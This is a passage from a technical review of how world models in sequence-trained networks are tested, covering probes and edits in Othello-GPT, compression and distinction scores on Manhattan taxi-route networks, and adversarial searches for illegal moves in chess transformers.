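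A low probe score is therefore evidence against a particular combination of network, probe and labels. Disc colours are the obvious labels to a person, but the rules treat the two players alike, so a network hardly needs them to predict legal moves. Studying Othello alone cannot settle the more general question of which descriptions a tester may choose from.

Even labels that linear probes read accurately do not fully describe the representation. Ordinary linear probes for three possible contents on each of 64 squares use 192 separate directions in the activations. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each content, and combines them. It matched the ordinary probes' 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters, and their directions could be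 recovered from it. Because both kinds of probe score the same, accuracy alone would not have revealed this shared structure.

### From squares to whole boards

An error rate of 1.7% means an average of 1.1 wrong squares per board. If errors were independent and equally likely everywhere, the share of boards with every square right would be

$$0.983^{64} \approx 0.33$$

or one in three.

A probe's errors are unlikely to be independent. One move can capture a whole line of discs, so a probe that misses the capture may get several squares wrong at once. Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy also falls towards the end of the game. Li and colleagues found that nonlinear probes of moderate size read a square most accurately when its content had stayed the same for some time, but not too long.

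When errors cluster like this, more boards are fully right. Suppose a probe got 0.1% of squares wrong in the first half of each game and 3.3% in the second half. Its average error would still be 1.7%, but if errors were independent within each half, about 53% of its boards would be fully right. The errors on the Alchemy texts followed the opposite pattern.

Li and colleagues do not report a score for whole boards. Nanda and colleagues give no overall figure either, but for each position they looked for the earliest layer at which their linear probes got all 64 squares right, and they plotted how often no layer did. Such failures become more common as the game goes on. At the probes' best accuracy, 0.4% of squares are wrong, so at most 26% of boards can contain an error and at least 74% must be perfect. If errors on different squares were independent, 77% of boards would be perfect.

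Both scores are available for a related task, reading chess positions from images. The system in *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) gets 99.57% of squares and 76.61% of boards right. If errors on different squares were independent, it would get 75.9% of boards right, so assuming independence gives a good estimate for that system.

The whole board is also a doubtful choice of unit for scoring Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the decoded board was fully correct with the first layer where the network's output gave the right set of legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves were often right at an earlier layer than the board. This also happened when they required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves legal.

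They suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. A perfect board may then be unnecessary, or the network may have learned the simpler rules because it could not compute a perfect board. An exact-match score counts both cases as the same failure.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses the board encoded in its activations by changing that board. They picked a position and a square, then adjusted the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board. Changing the square makes some moves legal and others illegal, so they checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the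 changed board.

The test is graded. If the altered board has N legal moves, the tester takes the network's N most probable moves and counts as errors the illegal moves on this list and the legal moves missing from it. Over 1,000 altered boards that could occur in a real game, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when the activations were left alone. Over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. The baseline is needed because changing one square leaves most legal moves as they were, so even an edit with no effect gives only two or three errors.

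These averages also limit how many edits could fail a pass-fail test. The predicted list and the true list have the same length, so each illegal move on the predicted list means that a legal move is missing, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors therefore means that at most 6% of the edits produced any errors. At least 94% produced exactly the right set of legal moves, and on the unreachable boards at least 97% did. Graded and pass-fail scores can differ little here because the averages are so close to zero.

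Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. Adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty", to erase a disc, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02. The same directions can therefore be used both to read the board and to change it, unlike the best-fitting probes for birth years in Llama.

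Lee and colleagues edited several squares at once and still found almost no errors. But their test differs from the earlier ones because they counted every move with a probability above 1% as predicted and tried a range of edit strengths on each test case.

Edits can also transfer between games whose probe directions only partly match. Chawla and colleagues trained one network on both standard Othello and a version in which trapped discs disappear. The probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 means identical. Yet edits using the standard Othello directions changed the network's predictions for the other game almost as well as edits using that game's own directions.

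### One algorithm or many local rules

Accurate probes and successful edits do not show how the network works out the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Jennifer Lin and colleagues examined the network's individual units, called neurons. Their best guess was that the network combines many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm.

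One neuron in an Othello network responds when the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, shifting the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This shift is sometimes wrong because the neuron responds regardless of the colours on B4 and C4, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The neuron does not apply this rule elsewhere on the board.

Lin and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect the 1,036 local patterns of discs that can make a move legal. They scored each neuron by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises missed patterns and false alarms. Neurons tied to a single move detected 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 above 0.99. When they counted all neurons with an F1 above 0.9, the share rose to 90.6%.

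Some readers of the post doubted that local rules and a real algorithm are mutually exclusive. One compared the network to a circuit that adds two numbers in parallel. Each part of the circuit performs a trivial check, and the algorithm is in how the parts fit together. If a short description could generate all the network's local rules, those rules might form a single algorithm too.

Another reader pointed to the limits of the architecture. A program can update the board after each move, which may take 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The network also cannot use the finished board from the previous move to compute the current one, because it finishes both at the same layer. On this view, partly reliable rules that correct one another may be close to the best such a network can do.

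*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, a 2025 follow-up, made the search for such rules more systematic by fitting a decision tree to each neuron, so that researchers can look up which neurons respond to a given rule. According to Cao and colleagues, it found the neurons for trapping discs mainly in layers 5 and 6.

This is all consistent with the claim that the network represents the board, because that claim is about board states and not the rules by which they change. But local rules would affect which positions the network still gets wrong. Lin and colleagues suggest that its rare illegal moves may come from unusual positions that its rules handle badly, and such positions count for very little in an average over random games.

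Cao and colleagues tested for the rules more directly by inserting illegal moves into games and training linear probes to detect them from the activations. The probes separated legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the probes also had to identify the broken rule, by sorting moves into four categories: legal, onto an occupied square, trapping nothing, and available only to the opponent. Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest to identify, even though probes can easily read which squares are full. Probes could read the board itself with 99.4% accuracy at the same layer, so nearly perfect accuracy on board states did not carry over to rule violations.

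*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) argues for the world model on different grounds. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven models of different designs, including GPT-2, Llama-2 and Mistral. After training on all the random games, each model made an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. If the second move had been as reliable as the first, the error rate would have stayed below 0.2%.

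Yuan and Søgaard then searched for the linear map that best aligned one model's activations with another's, and measured the cosine similarity after mapping. They reported similarities from 69% to 97%, which they consider stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided.

The similarity between Yuan and Søgaard's models is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two models can match each other without matching the board. The models had also trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Searching for the best match can also produce high similarity without a real match. When Chawla and colleagues shuffled their probe directions and then rotated one set to fit another, the similarity reached 0.68, compared with 0.98 for a real match. That baseline depends on the number of directions and activations, so it does not transfer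 to Yuan and Søgaard's models, but their table includes no equivalent baseline.

A more demanding test is whether the board shapes what a network learns next. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) fine-tuned Othello networks on small sets of examples with randomly generated outputs, then examined how the networks generalized to new games. A network that relied on the board would treat two lists of moves alike whenever they led to the same position. The networks did not do this, although nearly all the moves they had predicted before fine-tuning were legal.

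## Manhattan taxi routes and the map they imply

If two lists of Othello moves lead to the same board, the same continuations are legal after both. A tester can check whether a network's outputs follow this rule without reading its activations. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases a set of scores on this idea and applies them mainly to networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Almost every turn these networks predicted was legal, but they often allowed different continuations after two routes to the same place.

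### Exact recovery

The scores require a world that works like a deterministic finite automaton. Such an automaton has finitely many states and symbols, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Illegal symbols lead to a reject state with no exit, and a sequence is valid if it avoids that state.

Each sequence in the taxi world consists of an origin, a destination, a series of turns in eight compass directions, and an end marker. The state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. Manhattan has 4,580 intersections, which give about 21 million such pairs. Board games fit the same form, but planetary orbits do not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, by some of the same researchers, uses a different test for orbits.

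Let *q* be a state and *s* any sequence that leads to it. Write $L_W(q)$ for the set of continuations that are valid in the world from *q*, and $L_M(s)$ for the set that the network can produce after *s*, giving each symbol a positive probability. The network recovers the automaton if

$$L_M(s) = L_W(q)$$

for every state and every sequence that leads to it. This is a pass-fail standard for a whole network, and it has two halves. The network must never produce an invalid continuation, which is the property of soundness that *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests in chess networks. It must also be able to produce every valid continuation.

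Vafa and colleagues prove that a network recovers the automaton if and only if its next-symbol predictions are perfect, meaning that after every valid sequence it gives positive probability to all the legal symbols and no others. A sequence is valid exactly when each symbol is legal where it occurs, and the network can produce a sequence exactly when it gives each symbol positive probability there. So if its predictions are perfect at every step, the network can produce all the valid sequences and no others. Conversely, recovery implies perfect next-symbol predictions because the definition of recovery includes continuations of length one.

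The proof covers only perfect prediction. A network can predict legal symbols almost perfectly and still be far from recovery, so how often its next symbol is legal is not a reliable measure of how close it is to recovery.

### Legal moves without a board

To show this, Vafa and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and four in a row has no effect. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column still has room. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs, and a program picks one of the seven columns at random every time, ignoring all earlier moves. Each column has 1,001 possible heights, of which only one is full, so the share of states with no full column is

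$$\left(\frac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

Any move is legal in these states, so the program makes a legal move in over 99% of states without storing anything about the board.

Nearly all boards allow the same next move, so the next move can't be used to tell them apart. According to the Myhill–Nerode theorem, any two different states of an automaton with no redundant states can be told apart by some sequence that is valid from one and invalid from the other, but this sequence may be long.

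A tiny version of the game has two columns, left (L) and right (R), with room for three discs each. In state 1, the left column has one free space and the right column has two. In state 2, the left column has two and the right column has one. Both states allow L, R, LR and RL. The sequences RR, LRR and RLR are legal from state 1 but not from state 2, and each becomes illegal from state 2 only at its last move. These three sequences are the Myhill–Nerode boundary between state 1 and state 2. For a pair of larger boards in the paper, the shortest sequence in the boundary has four moves and the longest has 30, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards.

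### Compression and distinction

The distinction scores compare the true boundary between two states with the one the network implies. Suppose a network receives one list of moves that leads to state 1 and another that leads to state 2. It correctly accepts RR and LRR only after the first list, but it accepts RLR after both. It also accepts LL only after the first list, although LL is legal only from state 2.

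Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network gets right, which is two of three sequences. The network's own boundary consists of RR, LRR and LL. Precision is the share of this boundary that really is legal from state 1 and illegal from state 2, which is again two thirds. In symbols,

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_M|}{|B_W|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_M \cap D_W|}{|B_M|}$$

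where *B* is a boundary, *D* is the set of all sequences allowed in the first case and not in the second, and the subscripts stand for the world and the model.

For the compression score, the tester picks two sequences that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so anything in the network's boundary is a mistake. The pair scores 1 if the network's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

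Neither kind of score is enough by itself. The random Connect-4 program allows the same continuations after every list of moves, so its compression score is a perfect 1 but its distinction recall is 0.

Vafa and colleagues needed two approximations to apply this to real networks. Softmax gives every symbol some positive probability, so they counted a symbol as accepted only if its probability was above 0.01. They also could not list every continuation, so to test compression they sampled 30 complete continuations after one route and checked whether every symbol in them was also accepted after the other route.

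### The taxi networks

For two of the networks, the starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides in early 2014, but the routes between them were artificial. One network, with 89 million parameters, trained on 2.9 million shortest paths. The other, with 1.5 billion, trained on 31 million paths that were shortest after random delays were added to the streets. A third network, also with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 91 million random walks through the city and did not use the taxi data.

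| Network | Next turn legal | Location probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The next-turn scores of 1.00 are rounded, and none of the networks was perfect. An untrained network is also an easy baseline to beat. Intersections have about 2.15 outgoing streets on average, so a random choice among the eight directions would be legal about 27% of the time.

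The location probe is a linear probe that predicts the current intersection from the network's last layer. The three trained networks perform about the same on this probe and on the next-turn test. The random-walk network does far better than the other two on the new scores, though it still failed the compression test for half the pairs.

The low recall of the two networks trained on efficient routes has a less damaging explanation. Exact recovery requires a network to give a positive probability to every legal turn, including turns that take the taxi the wrong way. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give those turns zero probability, so it would fail to recover the map even if it represented every street.

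### One bad continuation fails a pair

A compression score is an average of strict pass-fail tests. If the 30 continuations have 80 turns each, a pair passes only if it passes all 2,400 checks. A network that independently failed one check in 3,500 would fail about half its pairs.

However, the failures are not independent. The shortest-paths network's compression score was 0.14 with 10 sampled continuations and 0.10 with 30. If every continuation of every pair had the same chance of failing, tripling the number would have reduced the score to 0.14³, or about 0.003. Some pairs must therefore match on almost every continuation while others fail quickly. The average score gives the share of pairs that pass, but it doesn't show whether a failed pair differs on one rare turn or across the whole neighbourhood.

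The length of the continuations also affects the compression score. The random-walk network scored 100% when only the next turn was compared and 50% when complete continuations were compared. Two different intersections may allow the same next turns, so the shorter test is unlikely to detect when the network confuses them.

The threshold has a similar effect. In a smaller set of tests, Vafa and colleagues varied it for the random-walk network:

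| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a threshold of 0.01, a pair of routes fails if a legal turn has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. Lowering the threshold prevents such failures, but at one in a million the network accepts so many turns that it hardly distinguishes between states, like the random Connect-4 program.

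Vafa and colleagues consider their conclusion stable because no threshold gives a perfect result on every score. That is right for exact recovery, but a threshold of 0.0001 gives scores of 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97, which most readers would probably call a fairly good map with some faults. The random-walk network's lead over the other two is more robust than the finding that half its pairs fail. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which reuses the taxi benchmark, keeps the threshold at 0.01.

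### Drawing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that would make a network's routes valid. They sampled routes for 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations and kept the true intersections. Where a route was possible on the real map, their algorithm added the real streets. When the network took a turn that did not exist, the algorithm invented a street in that direction, ending at the nearby intersection from which it could follow the most subsequent turns. Each intersection could have at most one street per direction and four outgoing streets in all, and in the main version no street could be longer than half a mile.

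The map for the random-walk network contains streets labeled "northwest" that point east, and many streets that would have to pass over others. The algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a few random errors could produce a map this distorted. They took valid routes and changed the direction of a random turn in 20% of them, to match the share of the network's routes that were invalid. The map reconstructed from these altered routes was much closer to the real one than the network's was. They conclude that the network's errors are not just occasional mistakes in transcribing a correct map.

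The control rules out isolated errors, after which the taxi continues from its true position, but not a network that has the right map and loses track of where the taxi is. Such a network would make a series of turns that suit some other intersection, and the algorithm would add nonexistent streets to fit them. The comparison is also by eye, with no score for how far each map is from the real one.

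### Detours

The detour test is more obviously relevant in practice. While a network generates a route, the tester sometimes replaces its turn with another legal one, either a random one or the one the network ranks lowest. A detour always leaves a path to the destination within the length limit. The table gives the share of routes that are still valid, by the probability of a detour at each turn.

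| Network | Kind of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | lowest-ranked | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
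| Random walks | lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A route in the shortest-paths data has about 38 turns, so if each turn has a 1% chance of being a detour, about 68% of routes would have none. The network completed 66% to 69% of routes, so a single detour was apparently enough to make almost any route fail.

The random-walk network, by contrast, completed at least 93% of routes when half its turns were overridden, even though it failed half the compression tests. Vafa and colleagues point out that the network with the best scores also handles detours best, which supports using the scores to rank these three networks. But a compression score of 0.50 does not mean that a network will fail on half of all detours.

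Later results further weaken the link between compression scores and success on detours. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller networks on the random walks, with six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary network scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with random detours. A variant trained to predict several coming turns jointly scored 0.32 but completed 87%. Their method, which also trains the network to predict its next internal state, scored 0.71 and completed 95%.

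### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same scores to the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Detours, which substituted a random legal move 10% of the time, confirmed the difference. The first network's games stayed valid 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the second's.

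In their account, the two networks performed similarly on the older tests, which is true for accuracy. But the championship copy made illegal next moves about 5% of the time, some 500 times the other's rate. At that rate, 30 complete continuations have little chance of all being acceptable, so the compression score of 0.00 partly magnifies a weakness the older test had already detected.

Championship players also avoid bad moves, just as the taxi's shortest paths avoid wrong turns, so a perfect predictor of their games would not recover the rules as defined here. An opening can also reveal how strong the players are, so a perfect predictor might predict different moves from the same board.

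The last test used large language models that were current in 2024. The models received statements about how three people sit in three seats, such as who is in seat 1, and judged whether a further statement was consistent with them. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the full arrangement, but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The best compression score was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. (The paper's text says that no model exceeded 40%, which its own table contradicts.)

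Each compression test here used five further statements, and a model failed the test if it judged any of them inconsistently. If errors were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean that it judged about 73% of individual statements consistently. That is still poor for a puzzle with six possible arrangements, but the pass-fail score of 21% makes it look worse.

### Bad routes from a good map

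*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models*, from 2025, objects to concluding from bad outputs that a network has no world model. It argues that anyone who draws this conclusion must either examine the network's internals or give reasons to think the tests fully draw out what the network can do. A network might represent the streets correctly but use that representation badly.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they derived a direction from its average activations, as Feng and colleagues did for countries and foods. By comparing new activations with these directions, they identified the taxi's location at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. When they passed each intersection's average through the network's output stage, the output favoured exactly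 the legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. Linear probes predicted which intersection each legal turn leads to with 89.2% accuracy at intersections they had not been fitted to.

They then tested whether the network uses these directions. They chose two intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves, and brought the taxi to the first. Subtracting the first intersection's direction and adding the second's made the network choose the right move for the second in 93% of 200 cases. The network never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in 8% of cases with a random intersection's direction.

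On a larger set of cases, the share of intersections that pass this test depends on the pass mark. The edit worked at least once for 99.3% of intersections, more than half the time for 94.0%, and every time for 65.8%. Even the last figure would be hard to explain if the model had no map.

The routes are bad because the network represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions that lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so many of the directions overlap. Usually the signal for the true intersection is much stronger than the rest. It weakens when a taxi has already made many turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. The signal for another intersection can then be stronger, and the network makes a turn that is legal at that other intersection. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of these errors cause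 no illegal turn, and the network often recovers its position within a few moves.

This explanation fits the compression failures closely. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection, so the failures arose later, during the continuations. They also kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was more than 60 moves away.

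A compression score depends a good deal on which destinations the tester samples. Teoh and colleagues excluded pairs more than 50 steps apart so that failures of long-range planning would not count as errors in the map. With the original sampling, Beckmann and colleagues measured 0.523 for the same ordinary network that had scored 0.65.

To test whether losing track of the position caused the failures, they added the correct intersection's direction after every move. Among routes between random pairs, the share without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691, and success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. The correction removed about two thirds of the routes with illegal turns, but only a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. Losing track of the position is clearly one cause. The remaining failures may come from imperfect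 corrections or from other faults, such as stopping in the wrong place.

The objection therefore succeeds against one of the two claims that Vafa and colleagues make. They define recovery by a network's outputs, so a single illegal turn shows that the random-walk network has not recovered the map in that sense, whatever we find in its internals. But they also describe the network's underlying world model as incoherent, and if a world model is an internal representation, the evidence now suggests that it is coherent. A passenger has reason to care about the first claim, while the second matters more to someone deciding whether to retrain the network from scratch or repair how it tracks its position.

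For the networks trained on efficient routes, the internal evidence mostly agrees with the bad scores. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the shortest-paths network and 17.1% in the noisy one, and changing the represented location rarely had the right effect. But how well the location can be identified depends on how the activations are read. In a separate test on the shortest-paths network, comparison with averages identified the location 53.9% of the time and a trained linear probe 92.3%, close to the 0.91 that Vafa and colleagues found. However, the probe's directions were worse for changing the network's moves.

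Compression can also be high when there is no map to speak of. Beckmann and colleagues followed a small network through its training on random walks:

| Training step | Intersections reliably identified | Routes without an illegal turn | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.404 |
| 1,500 | 8.8% | 3.3% | 0.000 |
| 10,000 | 71.1% | 48.5% | 0.081 |
| 45,000 | 97.6% | 87.0% | 0.329 |
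| 300,000 | 99.6% | 95.0% | 0.484 |

At step 200 the network could hardly complete a route, but its compression score was already close to its final value. After two routes to the same place, it often accepted the same continuations, but most of those continuations were wrong.

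## Chess models tested by searching for one illegal move

A network can score well on compression even if most of the continuations it accepts are illegal. Soundness, by contrast, requires that a network never continue a valid sequence with an invalid move, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity searched for counterexamples in chess and found many for each of 24 networks, including networks that play legal moves more than 99.9% of the time in ordinary games.

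### What soundness asks for

Write *W(s)* for the set of moves that are legal after a sequence of moves *s*, and *m(s)* for the move that the network plays. The network is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every valid sequence after which a legal move exists. In the main tests *m(s)* is simply the network's most probable continuation.

Exact recovery, the standard behind the taxi scores, also requires completeness, which means that the network can produce every legal continuation. Balogh and Jelasity drop this requirement because a 1967 result shows that no method can learn a sound and complete model from examples alone, even for the simple languages that finite automata generate. Soundness alone is at least possible in theory. Without completeness, the tester also no longer needs a probability threshold to decide which moves a network "accepts", and a network trained on good games isn't penalised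 for giving blunders almost no probability. But a network can be sound while producing only one legal move per position, so even a proof of soundness would leave open how much of the rest of the rules it had learned.

### Twenty-four networks and five opponents

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had already proposed chess for this kind of test. Balogh and Jelasity took their notation from that paper. It gives only the squares a piece leaves and enters, as in e2e4, so the network has to infer which piece is on e2.

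The 24 networks share one design, a 12-layer transformer with 86 million parameters. There is one network for each combination of six sets of training games and four training objectives. Three sets contain random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

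The first objective is ordinary next-symbol prediction. The second trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the squares from which a piece can legally move, and then over the squares that piece can reach. This teaches the rules more directly. The other two objectives add a linear board probe to each of the first two and train it together with the network.

Five programs then played white against every network, starting from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from that network's own training games. All five play only legal moves:

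- The illegal-move search tries each legal move, looks up the probability of the network's likeliest illegal reply, and picks the move for which this probability is highest.
- The probe attack picks the move after which the board probe is most wrong.
- The detour program, borrowed from the taxi tests, picks the legal move that the network ranks lowest.
- The random program picks any legal move.
- The friendly program picks the legal move that the network ranks highest, so it mostly just corrects the network's mistakes for white.

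### Rare errors and a program that looks for them

The illegal-move search was the strongest opponent. The table shows results for a variant that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies. The other columns give the share of each network's moves that were legal on 10,000 unseen games of the kind it trained on.

| Training games | Legal moves, next-symbol training | Legal moves, all-legal-moves training | Games failed, next-symbol training | Games failed, all-legal-moves training |
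|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.39% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 98.62% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 99.85% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 96.71% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 99.77% | 99.91% | 64.4% | 98.5% |
| 16 million Lichess | 99.85% | 99.98% | 48.1% | 95.1% |

Across all four training objectives, the networks trained on the three largest sets play legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Yet the search gets 20 of the 24 networks to play an illegal move in at least 91% of games. The exceptions are the four networks trained to predict the next symbol, with or without a joint probe, on the Stockfish and Lichess games.

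The two kinds of figure are easier to reconcile than they look. A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, so the search examines about 30 possible positions each turn. Suppose that a network errs in 0.14% of positions, as the one trained on 10 million random games does, and that these positions are scattered at random. Over 70 turns the search would find at least one with probability

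$$1 - (1 - 0.0014)^{30 \times 70} \approx 0.95$$

and the original search in fact succeeded in 97.2% of games. This is a rough estimate, since neighbouring positions are not independent. But it shows that a failure rate near 100% does not require a badly distorted model of the rules. Rare, scattered errors are enough if somebody can go looking for them.

However, the average error rate doesn't determine the result of the search. The Lichess network trained on next symbols has practically the same error rate, 0.15%, but failed in only about 39% of games under the original search. Training the Lichess network on all legal moves instead cut its average error rate to 0.02% but roughly doubled the share of games it failed, so the two scores rank these two networks in opposite order.

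### What counts as a failure

Part of the reversal comes from differences in how long the games last. A network trained on all legal moves isn't trained to prefer good ones, so its games run long, and many of these networks begin to fail abruptly after move 150, the maximum game length in their training data. A network trained on the games of competent players tends to finish sooner. Against the random program, the Lichess network trained on next symbols played games that averaged 50 moves, and only 11% ended in failure, so it presumably won most of them by checkmate. The Lichess network trained on all legal moves played games that averaged 132 moves, and 91% ended in failure. Scoring by game therefore tests the second network on many more moves than the first, including moves at lengths it never saw in training.

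Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 networks of the more recent Llama design, which made most of their errors before move 150. The search still led each of them to make an illegal move in at least 64% of games, so the length limit cannot fully explain the errors.

The network also fails if it declares the game over too early. In the search against the network trained on next symbols from 10 million random games, 44.5% of games ended with an illegal move and 50.2% with a false ending. The rest fit neither description and were probably outputs that are not moves. Counting only illegal moves would cut the headline figure for this network by more than half.

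Whether a false ending is an error depends on the training data. It is an error for a network trained on random games, because those games end only when the rules require it. But 70% of the Lichess games end early, usually because a player resigns, and the transcript marks a resignation with the same symbol as a checkmate. Against the friendly program, the Lichess network ended 21% of games too early and played an illegal move in 3%. Most of these failures may therefore be accurate predictions of when a person would resign.

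### A binary property measured by degrees

As a pass-fail test, soundness gives all 24 networks the same result. The experiments still distinguish between the networks because each game from each opening is a separate pass-fail test, and the share of failed games is a graded score. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which tests general language models on board games, similarly counts the games a model loses through illegal moves as well as the illegal moves themselves.

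When nearly every game ends in an illegal move, the number of moves before it can still separate the networks. Among networks trained on 10 million random games, the search led the one trained on next symbols to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games, after 52 moves on average. For the one trained on all legal moves, the figures were 99.2% and 81 moves. Balogh and Jelasity take longer games as a sign of resilience. That works here, but not for the Lichess network facing the random program, because their average includes games that the network finished without an error.

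The starting position provides a third scale. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the Lichess networks looked robust because their own good moves kept steering the game back to familiar positions. They replaced the familiar openings with random legal ones and repeated the attacks. These are the failure rates for the Lichess network trained on next symbols, with the first row worked out from the increases that they report:

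| Opening | Random program | Detour program | Illegal-move search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 11% | 7% | 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 17% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 37% | 86% |

The failure rate of the version with a joint probe rose in the same way, from about 35% to 80% under the illegal-move search. Most of the apparent soundness therefore depended on the openings. The detour program would have missed this on familiar openings, where it caused fewer failures than random moves did. A failure rate depends on the program that does the searching, and a better search can only raise the estimate of how fragile a network is.

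An earlier result suggests another explanation for the decline. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks on the same Lichess games and had them play Stockfish at its lowest level. A 16-layer network won 69.6% of games from the normal starting position and 16.7% after 20 random moves. Adding a direction for "high skill" to its activations raised the second figure to 43.2%, so after the random moves the network had apparently been predicting the moves of weak players. This can explain bad moves after a strange opening, but it explains illegal moves less well, because the weak players in the training data made only legal ones.

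### Probes that know more than the moves show

Balogh and Jelasity also give several reasons to doubt that the board a probe reads from a network's last layer has anything to do with the moves the network plays.

Joint training made the probes almost perfect but did not make the networks sounder. For the network trained on next symbols from 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces from 88% to 100%. Accuracy on all squares had been 96% before joint training, a higher figure because it includes empty squares. The illegal-move search succeeded in 97.2% of games without joint training and 97.6% with it. The probe attack caused more probe errors, but it won only 54% of games against the network without joint training, compared with 67% for the random program.

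They then compared the gradients of the move-prediction loss and the board-reading loss with respect to the activations. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the activations would increase that loss fastest. If move prediction and board reading depended on the same information, their gradients should be related. The average cosine distance between them was between 0.966 and 1.000 for all 24 networks, where 1 means a right angle. The gradients were therefore about as related as two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, which are also nearly at right angles.

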